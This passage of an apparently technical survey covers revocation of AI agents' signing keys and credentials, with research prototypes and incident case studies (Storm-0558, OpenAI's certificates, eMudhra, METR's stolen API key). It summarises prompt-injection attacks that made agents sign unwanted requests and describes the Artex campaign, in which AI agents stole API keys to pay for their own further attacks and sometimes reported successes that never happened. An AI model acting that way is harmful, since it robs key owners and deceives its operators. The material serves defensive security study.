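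The shop can't tell which of the two was the thief, but revoking the key stops both. The shop discovers the copy only when the real agent returns, which takes about a day at most if the agent visits daily and may never happen if it doesn't come back. A counter would also be hard to use with a key shared by ten agents, because they would have to agree on the next number before every signature.

#### The cost of so many keys

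Each service has to register each agent's key, and a person has to sign a mandate each time. The operator in the first table would need 2,000 registrations. At ten seconds each, the signing alone would take more than five and a half hours. An agent also couldn't use the system at a new site until somebody registered it there, whereas Web Bot Auth requires no prior arrangement. The design is therefore better suited to services where agents have accounts than to open browsing.

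Ganesan considers four kinds of attacker: someone who plants text for the agent to read, malicious software running under the same user account, someone who runs a fake service or watches the network, and someone who has altered a cloud machine's software image. Ganesan excludes attackers with administrator rights on the developer's computer and people who knowingly approve harmful actions.

Malicious software on the same computer is the hardest threat for the design to handle. It can't copy a key out of the hardware, but it can send the program signing requests. The program is supposed to reject requests from any process it didn't launch, but Ganesan admits that most desktop systems can't reliably prove which process sent a request. Actions that need a person's approval would remain protected.

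Ganesan also concludes that the design would have blocked three of five real incidents and contained the other two. This is a judgment based on accounts of the incidents, and nobody has replayed the attacks against a working system.

### Revoking an agent and everything it created

Agents can create other agents and pass on part of their authority. Suppose a coordinating agent creates three assistants and each assistant creates two helpers, making ten agents in all. If a thief steals the coordinator's key, revoking that key alone may not be enough, because the thief may already have used it to obtain a credential for an eleventh agent.

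*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that revoking an agent's credential should also revoke every credential that descends from it. It is a position paper and reports no tests, so this too is a design claim. A central registry signs each agent's credential, which contains the agent's public key and the most it may ever do. A new agent's credential can't allow more than its parent's or outlast it. Anyone checking the new agent follows the chain of credentials up to the registry and rejects the agent if any credential in the chain has been revoked.

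In the example, revoking a helper stops one agent, revoking an assistant stops three, and revoking the coordinator stops all ten, along with anything the thief created beneath it. A false alarm about the coordinator also stops all ten. The operator has a reason to protect the coordinator's key better than the rest and to use it less often.

The narrowing also limits what a thief can do with a key stolen from lower down the chain of delegation. If a helper may only read prices, a thief can't use its key to buy tickets, even if the site's own rules let any of the operator's agents buy. This works only if the site checks the credential's limits.

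Zou and colleagues describe three places to store an agent's key: a file that only one user account may read, for development; the operating system's protected key store, for production; and an isolated area of the processor, for the most sensitive uses. They write that the key never leaves its trusted boundary in any of the three. That is doubtful for the file, because malicious software running under the same account could read and copy it.

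Their security analysis assumes that the attacker can't extract an agent's key, so it covers hijacked agents but not key theft. If a key leaks, the design offers revocation and rotation. Rotation revokes the old credential, issues a new one under the same identity and ends the agent's active sessions. If services complied, ending those sessions would close a gap in Web Bot Auth, where a session can outlast the key that opened it.

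Zou and colleagues also say that revoking a parent credential instantly invalidates every credential below it. The registry can mark ten credentials as revoked in a single step, but services that hold stored copies still have to receive the update. For large numbers of agents, Zou and colleagues suggest combining stored copies with revocation notices, but they leave testing this to later work.

### What still has to happen after a revocation arrives

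A revocation notice can reach a company without reaching all of the company's servers. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, built a system to test this. An agent's calls to its tools go through gateways, which store a copy of the agent's permission. When the issuer withdraws the permission, it notifies a receiver, and the receiver has to pass the news on to its gateways. Liu and colleagues divide the process into six stages:

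| Stage | What is true when it is complete |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The issuer's system has queued a notice |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has begun refusing the permission and has sent a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set period |

An issuer that treats the acknowledgement as the end stops monitoring at C2, when the gateways may not have received the revocation yet. Records from the first four stages look the same whether every gateway is refusing the agent's calls or one has not received the revocation and is still accepting them.

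#### The test on 16 machines

Liu and colleagues set up 16 cloud machines, with two receivers that each controlled four gateways. They withdrew an agent's permission, then sent 225 calls, each of which would create a file or a database entry if it got through. They counted the results by checking the files and the database directly instead of relying on the gateways' responses.

When everything worked, the gateways refused all 225 calls. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its four gateways. That receiver still acknowledged the notice and stored it, so the revocation looked successful to the issuer. Its gateways let through all 112 calls sent to them, and every one took effect. After the researchers restored the connection and the gateways confirmed the change, the gateways refused every call again.

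They repeated this 30 times, then another 30 times on a second set of machines. The count was 112 every time because they had assigned exactly that many calls to the four gateways they cut off. The resulting 49.78% shows what happens once this particular connection breaks. As they point out, it does not estimate how often revocation fails in practice.

In a further test, a language model chose its own calls while working on ten benchmark tasks. With revocation working, it made 31 calls after losing its permission, and the gateways refused them all. With the connection broken, it made 344 such calls. All of them got through, and 145 changed a file or a database. The two totals aren't directly comparable, since an agent that meets a refusal tends to stop sooner. The agent passed the benchmark's check in only 4 of 60 runs.

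#### How to tell when a revocation is complete

Liu and colleagues also wrote a monitoring program that marks a revocation complete only when all the gateways have sent receipts, the observation period has ended, and independent records show that no forbidden call took effect. They compared it with two simpler rules on eight test cases, in only one of which the revocation was complete. A rule that waited for the receiver to store the notice wrongly marked the other seven complete. A rule that waited for the gateways' receipts made five errors. The monitor made none, but its designers had also written the test cases.

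The monitor needs a full list of gateways before it starts, and an operator that uses Web Bot Auth doesn't have one. A company whose proxies check signatures for many sites knows its own servers, so it could confirm to an operator that all of them had dropped a stolen key. The operator would still have to wait for everyone else who checks its signatures to drop the key.

The test concerned permissions to use tools, but a similar delay would also extend the exposure window for a signing key. Suppose an operator removes a stolen key at hour 74 and a large proxy company acknowledges an urgent notice a minute later. If one of the company's servers misses the update for six hours, the thief can use the key there until about hour 80, while the operator believes the company stopped accepting it at hour 74.

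#### Does a second route help?

Gateways that miss a revocation notice could learn about the revocation another way. Liu and colleagues simulated ten methods with 1,000 gateways. When an attacker blocked notices to a fifth of them, the method that combined notices with an independent way to catch up let through an average of 0.9 outdated calls per gateway, compared with about 50.5 when gateways regularly checked a shared log.

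The better result took about eight messages per gateway. When the attacker blocked half the gateways, the outdated calls rose only to about 1.7, but the messages rose to 9.5, which the researchers reported as a failure because it exceeded the limit of 8.1 they had set in advance. That limit reflects how many messages they chose to allow more than it reflects security, and an operator worried about a stolen payment key might gladly accept one or two more. The simulation used simplified models of the methods, and real products might behave differently.

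### What tests on the researchers' own cases can show

A single counterexample can disprove a general claim, even if the researchers chose it themselves. Sambrook and Sovio's 18 unwanted signatures are enough to show that locking a key in hardware doesn't by itself prevent misuse. Similarly, 112 calls succeeded after one revocation was acknowledged, so an acknowledged revocation may not have taken full effect.

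Claims that a defense works need much broader testing. From the 144 blocked attacks, Sambrook and Sovio calculate that the true success rate is probably no higher than 2.6%. That figure applies to attacks like the 12 they tried, repeated with the same wording. A new kind of attack could succeed more often. Changing a file name took their second language model from stopping every attempt to stopping none. The hash-based checks are less vulnerable to this because their result doesn't depend on how persuasive the attack is.

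The attacks' 18.1% success rate without the checks can't be used to estimate how often real agents sign things they shouldn't, either. The researchers told the models to follow every instruction they encountered, and they left a fourth model out of the total because only one attack in 48 succeeded against it. Both choices make the effect of the checks easier to see, but they also make the figure unrepresentative of ordinary agents.

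To rely less on their own software, Liu and colleagues repeated the test with an independently developed policy engine, the program that decides which calls to allow. The same number of calls got through, 112 of 225, so a mistake in their original gateways is unlikely to have caused the result. They still wrote the code that connected the parts themselves and decided where to break the connection.

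No test of these prototypes has followed the theft of a key that signs web requests from the break-in until the last site stops accepting the key. An operator could test the last stage itself by removing a key from its directory, continuing to sign harmless requests to its own pages with that key, and recording how long the proxy companies in front of those pages keep accepting the signatures.

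## Incidents in which signing keys and agent credentials were stolen or exposed

There appears to be no widely reported theft of a key that signs an agent's web requests. This is only weak evidence that such keys are safe, because few operators have been signing requests for long, and a site that receives a thief's requests finds valid signatures and so has no reason to report them.

A theft from a user of OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, comes fairly close to the theft of an operator's signing key. According to Bastion's *OpenClaw Infostealer Attack*, malware copied three files from the user's machine. One contained a gateway token, a bearer credential that lets a program connect to the agent as its owner. Another contained cryptographic keys for pairing and signing, with which a thief could pose as the user's device. The third described the agent's principles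 and behaviour, which might help a thief imitate it. But the keys only identified the user's device to the agent and its paired services, so a thief couldn't use them to sign requests to websites in a company's name.

An operator can also mistakenly publish the private half of its signing key in its key directory, along with the public half. Unlike an ordinary theft, this leak is visible in the operator's own directory. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* rates it as a serious fault, because anyone who reads the directory can then impersonate the operator's bots. Lumar, which makes software for checking websites, has a provisional test for the leak but has not yet measured the test's precision.

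The better-documented incidents involve keys that sign login tokens, apps or website certificates, and bearer credentials for online services.

### Microsoft's overdue signing key

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel. It reports that several sources link the group to the Chinese government.

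The group had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. When someone logs in to Microsoft's email, an identity system issues a token, a signed statement of who the person is. The mail system checks the signature and opens the mailbox. With the key, the group could forge tokens for other people's mailboxes. Each forged token carried Microsoft's signature and named a real user, although neither Microsoft nor the user was involved.

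#### Why an old consumer key opened government mail

The key belonged to Microsoft's consumer system and should have worked only for personal accounts. At customers' request, Microsoft had set up a single address where software could look up the keys for both consumer and enterprise accounts. But it didn't adequately update the software kits that programs used to check tokens, so some programs, including enterprise mail, accepted a token signed with either kind of key. The Board concludes that this flaw gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online account.

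An agent operator could have the same problem if it published a key for reading pages and a key for buying tickets in one directory, and sites didn't check what each key was for.

Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. It rotated enterprise keys automatically but still rotated consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. In 2021 it stopped rotating consumer keys altogether, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. It also had no system to alert staff when a key was too old, so the 2016 key was still valid in June 2023, 27 months after its planned retirement.

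The Board finds that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating its keys. Rotation might not have stopped the group, which could have taken a newer key if it still had access to wherever it found this one. Microsoft never found out how or when the group got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider who copied the key when it was created and a quantum computer that could break the cryptography. The group had been inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021, but Microsoft has no direct evidence that connects that intrusion to the one in 2023. The Board considers it unresolved whether the group obtained other keys.

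#### A customer noticed first

The US State Department detected the intrusion on 15 June 2023, a month after the first known misuse. Its security staff had written an alert rule for unusual mailbox access, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, which few if any of the other victims had. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been mistaken for normal use. The department investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

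Because the tokens were valid, Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen login details or broken into users' devices. On Microsoft's initial advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suspected that the group was taking tokens from victims' devices, especially iPhones and iPads, and spent two days collecting as many devices as it could. On 26 June, Microsoft realised that someone was signing tokens with a Microsoft key.

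The US Commerce Department learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft first dated the access to 21 June, but logs it supplied later showed that the group had been reading the department's mail since 6 June.

The Board believes Microsoft could probably have caught the forged tokens itself by checking whether tokens matched the way its own system generates them. Similarly, an operator can compare a transparency log with its own list of signatures.

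#### Ending the key's use

The Board says the group first accessed mailboxes on 15 May and the key was invalidated on 24 June, 40 days later. The Board doesn't explain how the key could have been invalidated two days before Microsoft recognised the forgeries. Between 21 and 24 June, after the State Department had reported the intrusion, the group got into six more of the department's accounts.

Besides invalidating the key, Microsoft had to clear cached data derived from it in its other systems so that earlier tokens would stop working. Microsoft could do this quickly because it controlled those systems, but an agent operator can't clear the caches of the websites its agents visit.

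The group kept trying to use the key after Microsoft invalidated it. This helped the investigation, because Microsoft's identity system had stopped signing with that key, so any new signature had to come from the group. Websites could help an agent operator in the same way by reporting requests signed with a key the operator has removed. These reports would show which sites the thief was visiting and from which network addresses, but Web Bot Auth doesn't provide a way to send them.

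### Why OpenAI delayed revoking its macOS certificates

Apple gives developers certificates for signing their apps, so that a Mac can tell who made each app. On 31 March 2026, an automated job that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used software library. The job had access to OpenAI's signing certificate and the credentials for submitting apps to Apple. A thief who got both might have been able to pass off malware as ChatGPT, Codex or Atlas.

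OpenAI judged in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (10 April 2026) that the attacker had probably not obtained the certificate, based partly on when the malicious code ran and when the job received the certificate. It also found no malware signed in its name. It still treated the certificate as compromised, issued new versions of its apps signed with a new one, and planned to revoke the old one on 8 May, which would leave it valid for 38 days after the exposure.

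#### What notarization covered in the meantime

OpenAI relied on a second check called notarization, in which Apple scans an app submitted by its developer and records its approval. By default, macOS blocks downloaded apps that lack this approval. OpenAI worked with Apple to stop new approvals for software signed with the old certificate.

If a thief had copied the certificate on 31 March and used it to sign a fake ChatGPT app on 20 April, the signature would have been valid. But Apple would have refused to notarize the app, so a Mac would have blocked it unless the user overrode the protection.

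Blocking new notarizations could not undo any that a thief had already obtained, so OpenAI reviewed every notarization made with the exposed credentials and found no unexpected ones. The record of notarizations worked somewhat like a transparency log, because OpenAI could search it for apps that someone else had submitted in its name.

If OpenAI had revoked the certificate immediately, macOS could have blocked new downloads and first launches of its genuine older apps, which were signed with the same certificate. OpenAI said it was giving users 30 days to update before revoking the certificate, and would revoke it sooner if it found signs of misuse.

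I think the delay was reasonable, because theft was unlikely and a thief would also have had to get past notarization. Neither reason would usually apply to an operator that knows its Web Bot Auth key has been stolen, since the thief's requests don't need anyone else's approval. The operator can also switch its own signing machines to a new key within minutes, whereas OpenAI had to wait for people to update apps on their own computers.

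Revocation can still confuse people. In *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user reported finding Codex in their Mac's bin and suspected a quarrel between Apple and OpenAI. An Apple engineer replied with a link to OpenAI's notice about Axios. A single complaint doesn't show how many users had trouble.

#### A name that stays the same when the key changes

Some businesses allow only listed apps to run on their Macs. After a certificate change, OpenAI told them that its Team ID, Apple's identifier for a developer, was unchanged but the certificate's fingerprint was new. Businesses that listed OpenAI by fingerprint had to update it or their Macs would block the new apps, while those that used the Team ID might not have to do anything.

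Listing the Team ID is more convenient, but it doesn't distinguish software signed with the old certificate from software signed with the new one, so a business that does this depends on Apple to block the old certificate. Similarly, a site that recognises an agent operator by its web address depends on the verifier to drop a stolen key.

#### The second exposure

OpenAI reported another incident on 13 May, five days after the date it had set for revoking the old certificate. Malware distributed through TanStack, a collection of open-source software, had reached two employees' computers and, through them, some of OpenAI's internal code repositories. These repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's iOS, macOS and Windows products, according to its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026).

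OpenAI said the attackers took "limited credential material" but didn't specify whether this included signing keys. It found no misuse. It replaced the certificates, again had new notarizations stopped, and planned to revoke the old macOS certificate on 12 June, 30 days after the announcement.

The certificate that OpenAI introduced after the Axios incident seems to have needed replacing within about two months. OpenAI had started to introduce protections after that incident, including a setting that makes computers wait before installing newly published packages, but the two employees' computers didn't have the setting yet. Replacing an exposed key did little to protect the next one, because attackers could still reach OpenAI's signing secrets by another route.

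### Certificate-authority keys that anyone could work out

In October 2026, browser makers learned that eight keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, were unsafe. The keys were for its intermediate certificates, which a certificate authority uses to issue other certificates. Six were for issuing certificates to websites, and two were for issuing software-signing certificates to publishers.

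The Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates From Indian Firm eMudhra?* reports that all eight secret keys were smaller than 256, and one was the number 4. A computer can find numbers that small almost instantly, so nobody had to break in to get the keys. A secret key of this type should be a random number of about 116 digits. The public key is computed from it, and nobody can feasibly reverse that computation if the number is large and random.

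eMudhra blamed a fault in its key ceremony, the formal procedure in which a certificate authority creates its keys. It said the procedure had produced a second, weak set of keys alongside the strong ones, and that the weak set was the one published to the browser makers, as The New Indian Express' *How a flaw in eMudhra's digital keys raised concerns over internet security* (2026) reports.

Anyone who worked out one of the six website keys could issue a certificate in eMudhra's name for any website, even if the site's owner had never heard of eMudhra. To use the false certificate, an attacker would also have to intercept a visitor's connection to the site.

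eMudhra created the keys on 30 April 2025. An independent researcher who goes by "Wayne" reported the fault on 17 October 2026, nearly 18 months later. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, confirmed it by recovering the keys itself. Wayne later published a message signed with one of them, according to The Indian Express' *'Potentially catastrophic'* (2026). The signature proved that Wayne had the key, but not that nobody else had found it earlier.

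#### When software stopped trusting the keys

Akshita Singh's *Eight eMudhra certificate authority keys compromised* gives the same dates as The Free Press Journal for the four largest companies' blocks:

| Software | When it stopped trusting the certificates | How the change arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 17 October, within hours of the report | An automatic update to its list of blocked keys |
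| Firefox | 17 October, in under three hours | An automatic update to its list of blocked certificates |
| Apple's systems | 19 October | A block by Apple |
| Android | 19 October | An update through Google Play Services |
| Microsoft's systems | 20 October | A block by Microsoft |
| Programs written in Go | When someone rebuilds and installs them | A corrected version of Go |
| Other software with its own list of trusted authorities | When its administrator updates it | A manual update |

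The browser blocks took effect without an update or restart, according to The Indian Express' *Why Google, Mozilla, other browsers blocked eMudhra certificates over security lapse*. Some copies of Firefox can't receive the list automatically because of their settings. Mozilla released new versions of the browser for them, according to Mint's *eMudhra intermediate CA certificates compromised* (2026). On a Mac or a server, old tools that keep their own list of trusted authorities may have continued to accept the certificates long after the browser on the same machine stopped.

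Chrome and Firefox could act within hours partly because the block did little harm to honest users. eMudhra said it had put only one of the eight certificates into production and that none had been used to issue certificates to websites or anyone else. Google was more careful with the root certificate above them, scheduling its removal for 27 October, ten days after the report, and warning that some legitimate websites might stop working in Chrome.

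#### What these keys could do to a key directory

An attacker with one of eMudhra's six website keys could have made a false certificate for any operator's domain. If the attacker could also redirect a verifier's connection, they could then have passed off a false key directory as the operator's.

A verifier is usually a program on a server, so blocks sent to browsers don't protect it. If a site checked agents' signatures with a Go program that trusted eMudhra's root certificate, the program would have kept trusting the unsafe keys until someone rebuilt it, even though the site's administrator could have been safe browsing with Chrome on the evening of 17 October. Sites that leave the checking to a large proxy company depend on that company's response. Cloudflare deployed protections across its services and found no active exploitation there.

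Updating the verifier might not remove a false directory it had already stored, so the administrator should also delete the stored directories and fetch them again.

Google said that no website certificates issued with the six keys had appeared in public transparency logs before Chrome blocked them. This is good evidence that browsers which reject unlogged certificates did not accept forged ones. It is weaker evidence for verifiers that don't check the logs, because they would accept a forged certificate that the attacker never logged.

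Operators could make a similar mistake with their signing keys, which Cloudflare instructs them to generate themselves. If their software doesn't supply enough randomness, someone might be able to work out the secret key from the directory alone. The operator would find no sign of a break-in, and rotating the key with the same software would produce another weak one.

### Stolen bearer credentials and the account holder's name

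When a thief uses a stolen bearer credential for an AI service, the service bills the account holder and records the use under the account holder's name.

In March 2026, an attacker stole an API key from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A researcher was running AI agents through a web app on a personal cloud server. A fault in the app disabled its login check, which exposed it to the public internet for several days. Through the app, the attacker took the key that the agents used for a model developer's service. METR (2026) reported that the attacker used around $600,000 worth of credits over about three weeks. The developer had given METR the credits for free.

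#### Why heavy use looked normal

METR runs large tests that use models heavily, so a sharp increase in usage didn't immediately look suspicious. Its staff were also used to seeing error messages about usage limits, many of them spurious, and its internal dashboard didn't show all of them the requests refused because of those limits. Since METR wasn't paying for the credits, no bill arrived to alert it, and it couldn't set a spending limit on the key.

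METR investigated after it realised the extra use didn't come from one of its tests. It traced the theft to the researcher's server, shut the server down, replaced the credentials on it and informed the model developer. It has since added spending alerts where it can and now monitors its keys for unusual use.

In the developer's records, three weeks of requests would have appeared to come from METR because they were made with its valid key. If the attacker had used the models to plan a crime, investigators would have come to METR first. METR could have pointed to the compromised server in its defence, but only after discovering the compromise.

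A spending limit would have reduced the loss even if nobody had noticed the theft sooner. With a cap of $5,000 a day, for example, the attacker could have used at most $105,000 in three weeks. But a cap low enough to reduce the loss substantially might also have interrupted METR's own large tests.

Narrow scope protected METR's most sensitive access. The stolen key worked only for publicly available models, because METR keeps the credentials for unreleased models separate and the researcher had none of them. At xAI, by contrast, a key that an employee exposed on the code-sharing site GitHub gave access to private models. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that for two months anyone could have used the key to query models apparently made for working with internal data from Elon Musk's companies.

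#### When a supplier holds the credentials

In August 2025, thieves used access tokens that companies had entrusted to Salesloft, which supplies a website chat agent called Drift. Many customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they keep customer records, and Drift held a token for each connection.

Google's threat researchers found that thieves had used stolen Drift tokens to export data from these accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. To Salesforce, the requests appeared to come from an app that each customer had approved. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens. Because Salesforce both issued and checked the tokens, this ended the thieves' access everywhere at once. It also disconnected Drift for customers whose data had not been stolen.

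The affected companies had to answer to their own customers for the theft. Cloudflare, one of them, apologised and accepted responsibility for its choice of tools. It also found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them. Revoking the Drift tokens would not have disabled those API tokens.

#### Stolen keys that paid for further thefts

Amazon found a larger campaign in autumn 2026. Attackers were using Artex, an open-source program that directs AI agents to test computer systems for weaknesses, to steal API keys from AI apps exposed to the internet. The agents checked which keys worked, added those to a shared pool, and used the pool to pay for the language models that ran them, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. The owners of the stolen keys were therefore charged for the agents' search for more victims. A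 model provider that looked up who was running the agents would have found the victims' accounts first.

Amazon detected the campaign with MadPot, its network of decoy systems. Some of the decoys imitated popular services for reaching language models, and the attackers' agents sent these decoys requests containing records of the agents' own operations. The decoys worked because the agents were looking for new services to use.

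Amazon notified customers who might have been affected. CJ Moses writes on Amazon's security blog that MadPot captured the agents' requests between 3 October and 5 November. Cybernews gives these as the dates the campaign began and was disrupted, but the thefts may have begun earlier. The dates also don't show how long any one key worked or who cancelled it.

### Undetected thefts and missing totals

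The dates in these cases give some idea of how long a theft or exposure can go unnoticed, which the theoretical calculations could not supply.

| Case | Time before anyone is known to have noticed | Time from then until the key or certificate stopped working |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 2016 key | At least 31 days of misuse | 9 days |
| OpenAI's certificate after Axios | At most 10 days | At least 28 days, as planned |
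| eMudhra's weak keys | Up to 535 days | Hours to 3 days in the main browsers and operating systems |
| METR's API key | About 3 weeks | Not published, but METR acted immediately |

Three weeks is long enough for rotation to make a difference. By the earlier formula, a thief who steals a 30-day key at a random moment and goes unnoticed for 21 days can use it for about 13.7 days on average. With a 7-day key, the average is 3.5 days. But these averages hold only if the thief can't take the next key. The attacker in the METR incident had set up lasting access to the researcher's server and could have copied any new key stored there.

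These cases can't show how long stolen keys and credentials typically stay usable, because they include only thefts and exposures that somebody noticed. Suppose thieves copy ten keys. Two owners notice and revoke their keys after three weeks, and the other eight keys work until they expire. Published reports would then suggest that stolen keys work for three weeks, when most worked for longer. Reports may also leave out thefts that ended quickly and did little harm, since companies have less reason to publish those. The first omission makes the average too short and the second makes it too long, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

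Even when misuse of a stolen key is detected, the recorded start date may be too late. Microsoft dated the first misuse of its key to 15 May 2023, but the Board heard that the intrusion might have begun earlier, because Microsoft based that date on logs that it normally kept for 30 days. The key could have been stolen years before that.

Most accounts of these incidents come from the company that lost the credential, and they can be wrong. In September 2023, Microsoft wrote that Storm-0558 had most probably found the key in a file saved when a program crashed. Microsoft soon realised it had no evidence that such a file contained the key, but it didn't correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Cyber Safety Review Board. OpenAI's own account is the only public source for its judgment that the attacker probably didn't get its certificate in March 2026.

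The reports don't show how common these thefts are, either, which would require knowing how many keys were in use and how many were stolen. The agents' records in the Artex campaign listed hundreds of targets, but Amazon warned that the attackers may not have breached all of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) describes research by the security company Check Point, which found that the agents sometimes report successes that never happened. The internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 machines with an Artex control panel open to the internet. About 650 were in two blocks of identically configured machines, which leaves roughly 815 that looked like separate installations. Censys counted installations rather than thefts, and some users may have been testing their own systems.

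## Measurements of how quickly keys are rotated and revoked

Incident reports leave out thefts that nobody noticed. Large scans of public keys and revocation lists avoid part of this problem, because anyone can collect this data and measure how long owners keep a key and how soon they revoke one they know to be unsafe.

No one appears to have published measurements of how old the keys that sign agents' web requests are, how long directories let verifiers keep copies of them, or how long verifiers accept a key after its removal. The figures published so far cover adoption. The best available evidence on rotation and revocation comes from website certificates, signed software, email and login services, which have used public keys for longer.

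### Who signs, and how many key directories exist

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that only one of the 30 agents it documented, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, signed its requests. Six others used browser identification strings like Chrome's and connected from home or local IP addresses. More operators sign now. In August 2026 Lumar listed Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, as signing by default, but called the signing protocol niche on the open web.

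Cloudflare scans popular websites every week for their support of agent standards and has published the results since April 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026). The scan starts from the 200,000 most visited domains, leaves out categories such as ad servers, and checks each remaining site for a key directory, among other things. *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, by Jesus and Morrison, gives figures for several standards but none for key directories. For example, 78% of sites had a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what they may fetch, and fewer than 15 sites had adopted either of two newer agent standards.

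A count of key directories on popular sites would also be hard to interpret. As Jesus and Morrison point out, a site that only serves pages doesn't need a directory, because it sends no requests to other sites. If 50 of the 200,000 domains had one, those 50 could be most of the operators that run agents or a small fraction of them. A June 2026 scan by the security company Hard2bit (2026) has the same problem. None of the 59 large European companies and agencies it scanned published a key directory, but few of them may have had agents that needed one.

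In a much larger scan, *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) probed 36.1 million domains for agent cards, the files that describe agents in the Agent2Agent protocol. It found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. Signatures are optional on these cards, and the validity check required only the mandatory fields, so far fewer than 310 may be signed.

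### How a census of signing keys could work

The same method would find many key directories, since they usually sit at a fixed path too, but it would miss some. For example, the directory Cloudflare lists for its own URL-scanning bot is on a subdomain, which a scan of registered domains wouldn't reach. A census could add addresses from public lists of bots, or from the Signature-Agent headers that a large proxy company receives.

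Fetching a directory once shows its cache lifetime and any dates attached to its keys. But when SANS, a security training organisation, examined a signed bot request, the key in the bot's directory had no start or end date. An outsider can't tell how old such a key is, and if a thief steals it, there is no expiry date to limit its use.

Repeated fetches would reveal the age of keys that carry no dates. Suppose a key is absent from a weekly scan on day −7, present in every scan from day 0 to day 56, and absent again on day 63. The operator therefore published it for between 56 and 70 days.

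A key may also disappear and later return. *From the Beginning* (2021), a study of 15 years of key changes in DNSSEC, the system that signs the internet's domain-name records, counts a returning key as new because its second period of use is separate from the first. In a census of agents' keys, a returning key would be worth investigating, because the operator might have restored an old backup or an attacker with control of the directory might have put a stolen key back.

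A census would not show why a key disappeared, since a planned rotation and an emergency removal look the same from outside. It also would not show how verifiers responded.

### How owners responded to Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a fault in OpenSSL, the software that many websites used for encrypted connections. It let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, which could include the site's secret key, and left no trace in ordinary logs. When researchers disclosed it on 7 April 2014, every affected owner had reason to replace its key and revoke the old certificate. That shared start date made it possible to measure how long owners take.

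In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014), Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues studied certificates from the million most popular websites. They used internet-wide scans from October 2013 to 28 April 2014 and checked the certificate authorities' revocation lists on 6 May, according to *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024), a survey of such studies.

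Three weeks after the disclosure, more than 73% of the vulnerable certificates had not been replaced, and more than 87% had not been revoked. If nearly all the revoked certificates had also been replaced, about half of the owners who got a new certificate left the old one valid, so a thief with the old key could continue to impersonate their sites.

Revocations also dropped sharply at weekends, even just after the disclosure, which suggests that people were doing the work by hand. *RITM* (2016) analysed about 1.38 million revocations from 254 lists and found the highest rate on 16 and 17 April, nine or ten days after the disclosure. Cloudflare revoked the certificates it managed for its customers at about that time, so a single company probably accounts for much of the peak.

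These figures measure the response delay in the formula for the exposure window, because the disclosure gave every owner the same date of detection. If an agent operator took 21 days to remove a key it knew to be unsafe, and verifiers cached its directory for a day, the stolen key would work for up to 22 days after detection. Reducing the cache life to five minutes would shorten that by less than 5%.

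Agent operators should be able to act faster than website owners did in 2014, though no data yet shows that they do. An operator can remove a key by editing its own directory, while a website owner had to ask a certificate authority to revoke it. An operator with evidence of a theft also has a stronger reason to hurry than most website owners had, because they knew only that their key might have leaked.

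#### When revocation would break working sites

Certificate authorities sometimes leave certificates unrevoked to avoid disrupting honest users. In 2020 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, found a fault in how it checked whether it was allowed to issue certificates for a domain. It published a list of three million affected certificates and began revoking them, but held off revoking many that sites were still using, because visitors would have seen warnings.

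*Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) tracked the status of 49 million certificates. It found that Let's Encrypt had revoked 773,128 of the certificates on the list by the time they expired, while about 297,000 were never revoked. Nobody had stolen the keys to these certificates, so leaving the certificates valid did less harm than it would have after a theft.

Apart from that event, Let's Encrypt had revoked 0.35% of its certificates in the sample, and other authorities had revoked 1.5% of theirs. These percentages don't measure how common key theft is, because owners revoke certificates for many other reasons, such as closing a website, and a stolen key's certificate may expire before anyone notices the theft.

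### Late revocation of stolen software-signing certificates

*The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) combined seven datasets to measure the time between a Windows code-signing certificate's first use on malware and its revocation. Certificate authorities took more than five months on average to revoke stolen certificates.

Even then, some of the malware remained valid. Windows can still trust a program after its certificate is revoked if an independent timestamp shows that it was signed before the revocation date, which the certificate authority chooses. For example, a thief might copy a publisher's key on 1 March and sign malware on 10 March, with a genuine timestamp. When the authority hears of the theft in April, it could set the revocation date to 1 March, and Windows would reject the malware, but if it chose 1 April, Windows would still accept it.

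Kim and colleagues found real cases in which the authority chose too late a date. These cases are failures of the third rule in the ticket example.

The five-month average covers only certificates that researchers had found on malware. If a thief used a key sparingly, the theft would be less likely to appear in this data or in the incident reports.

### Rotation of email and login keys

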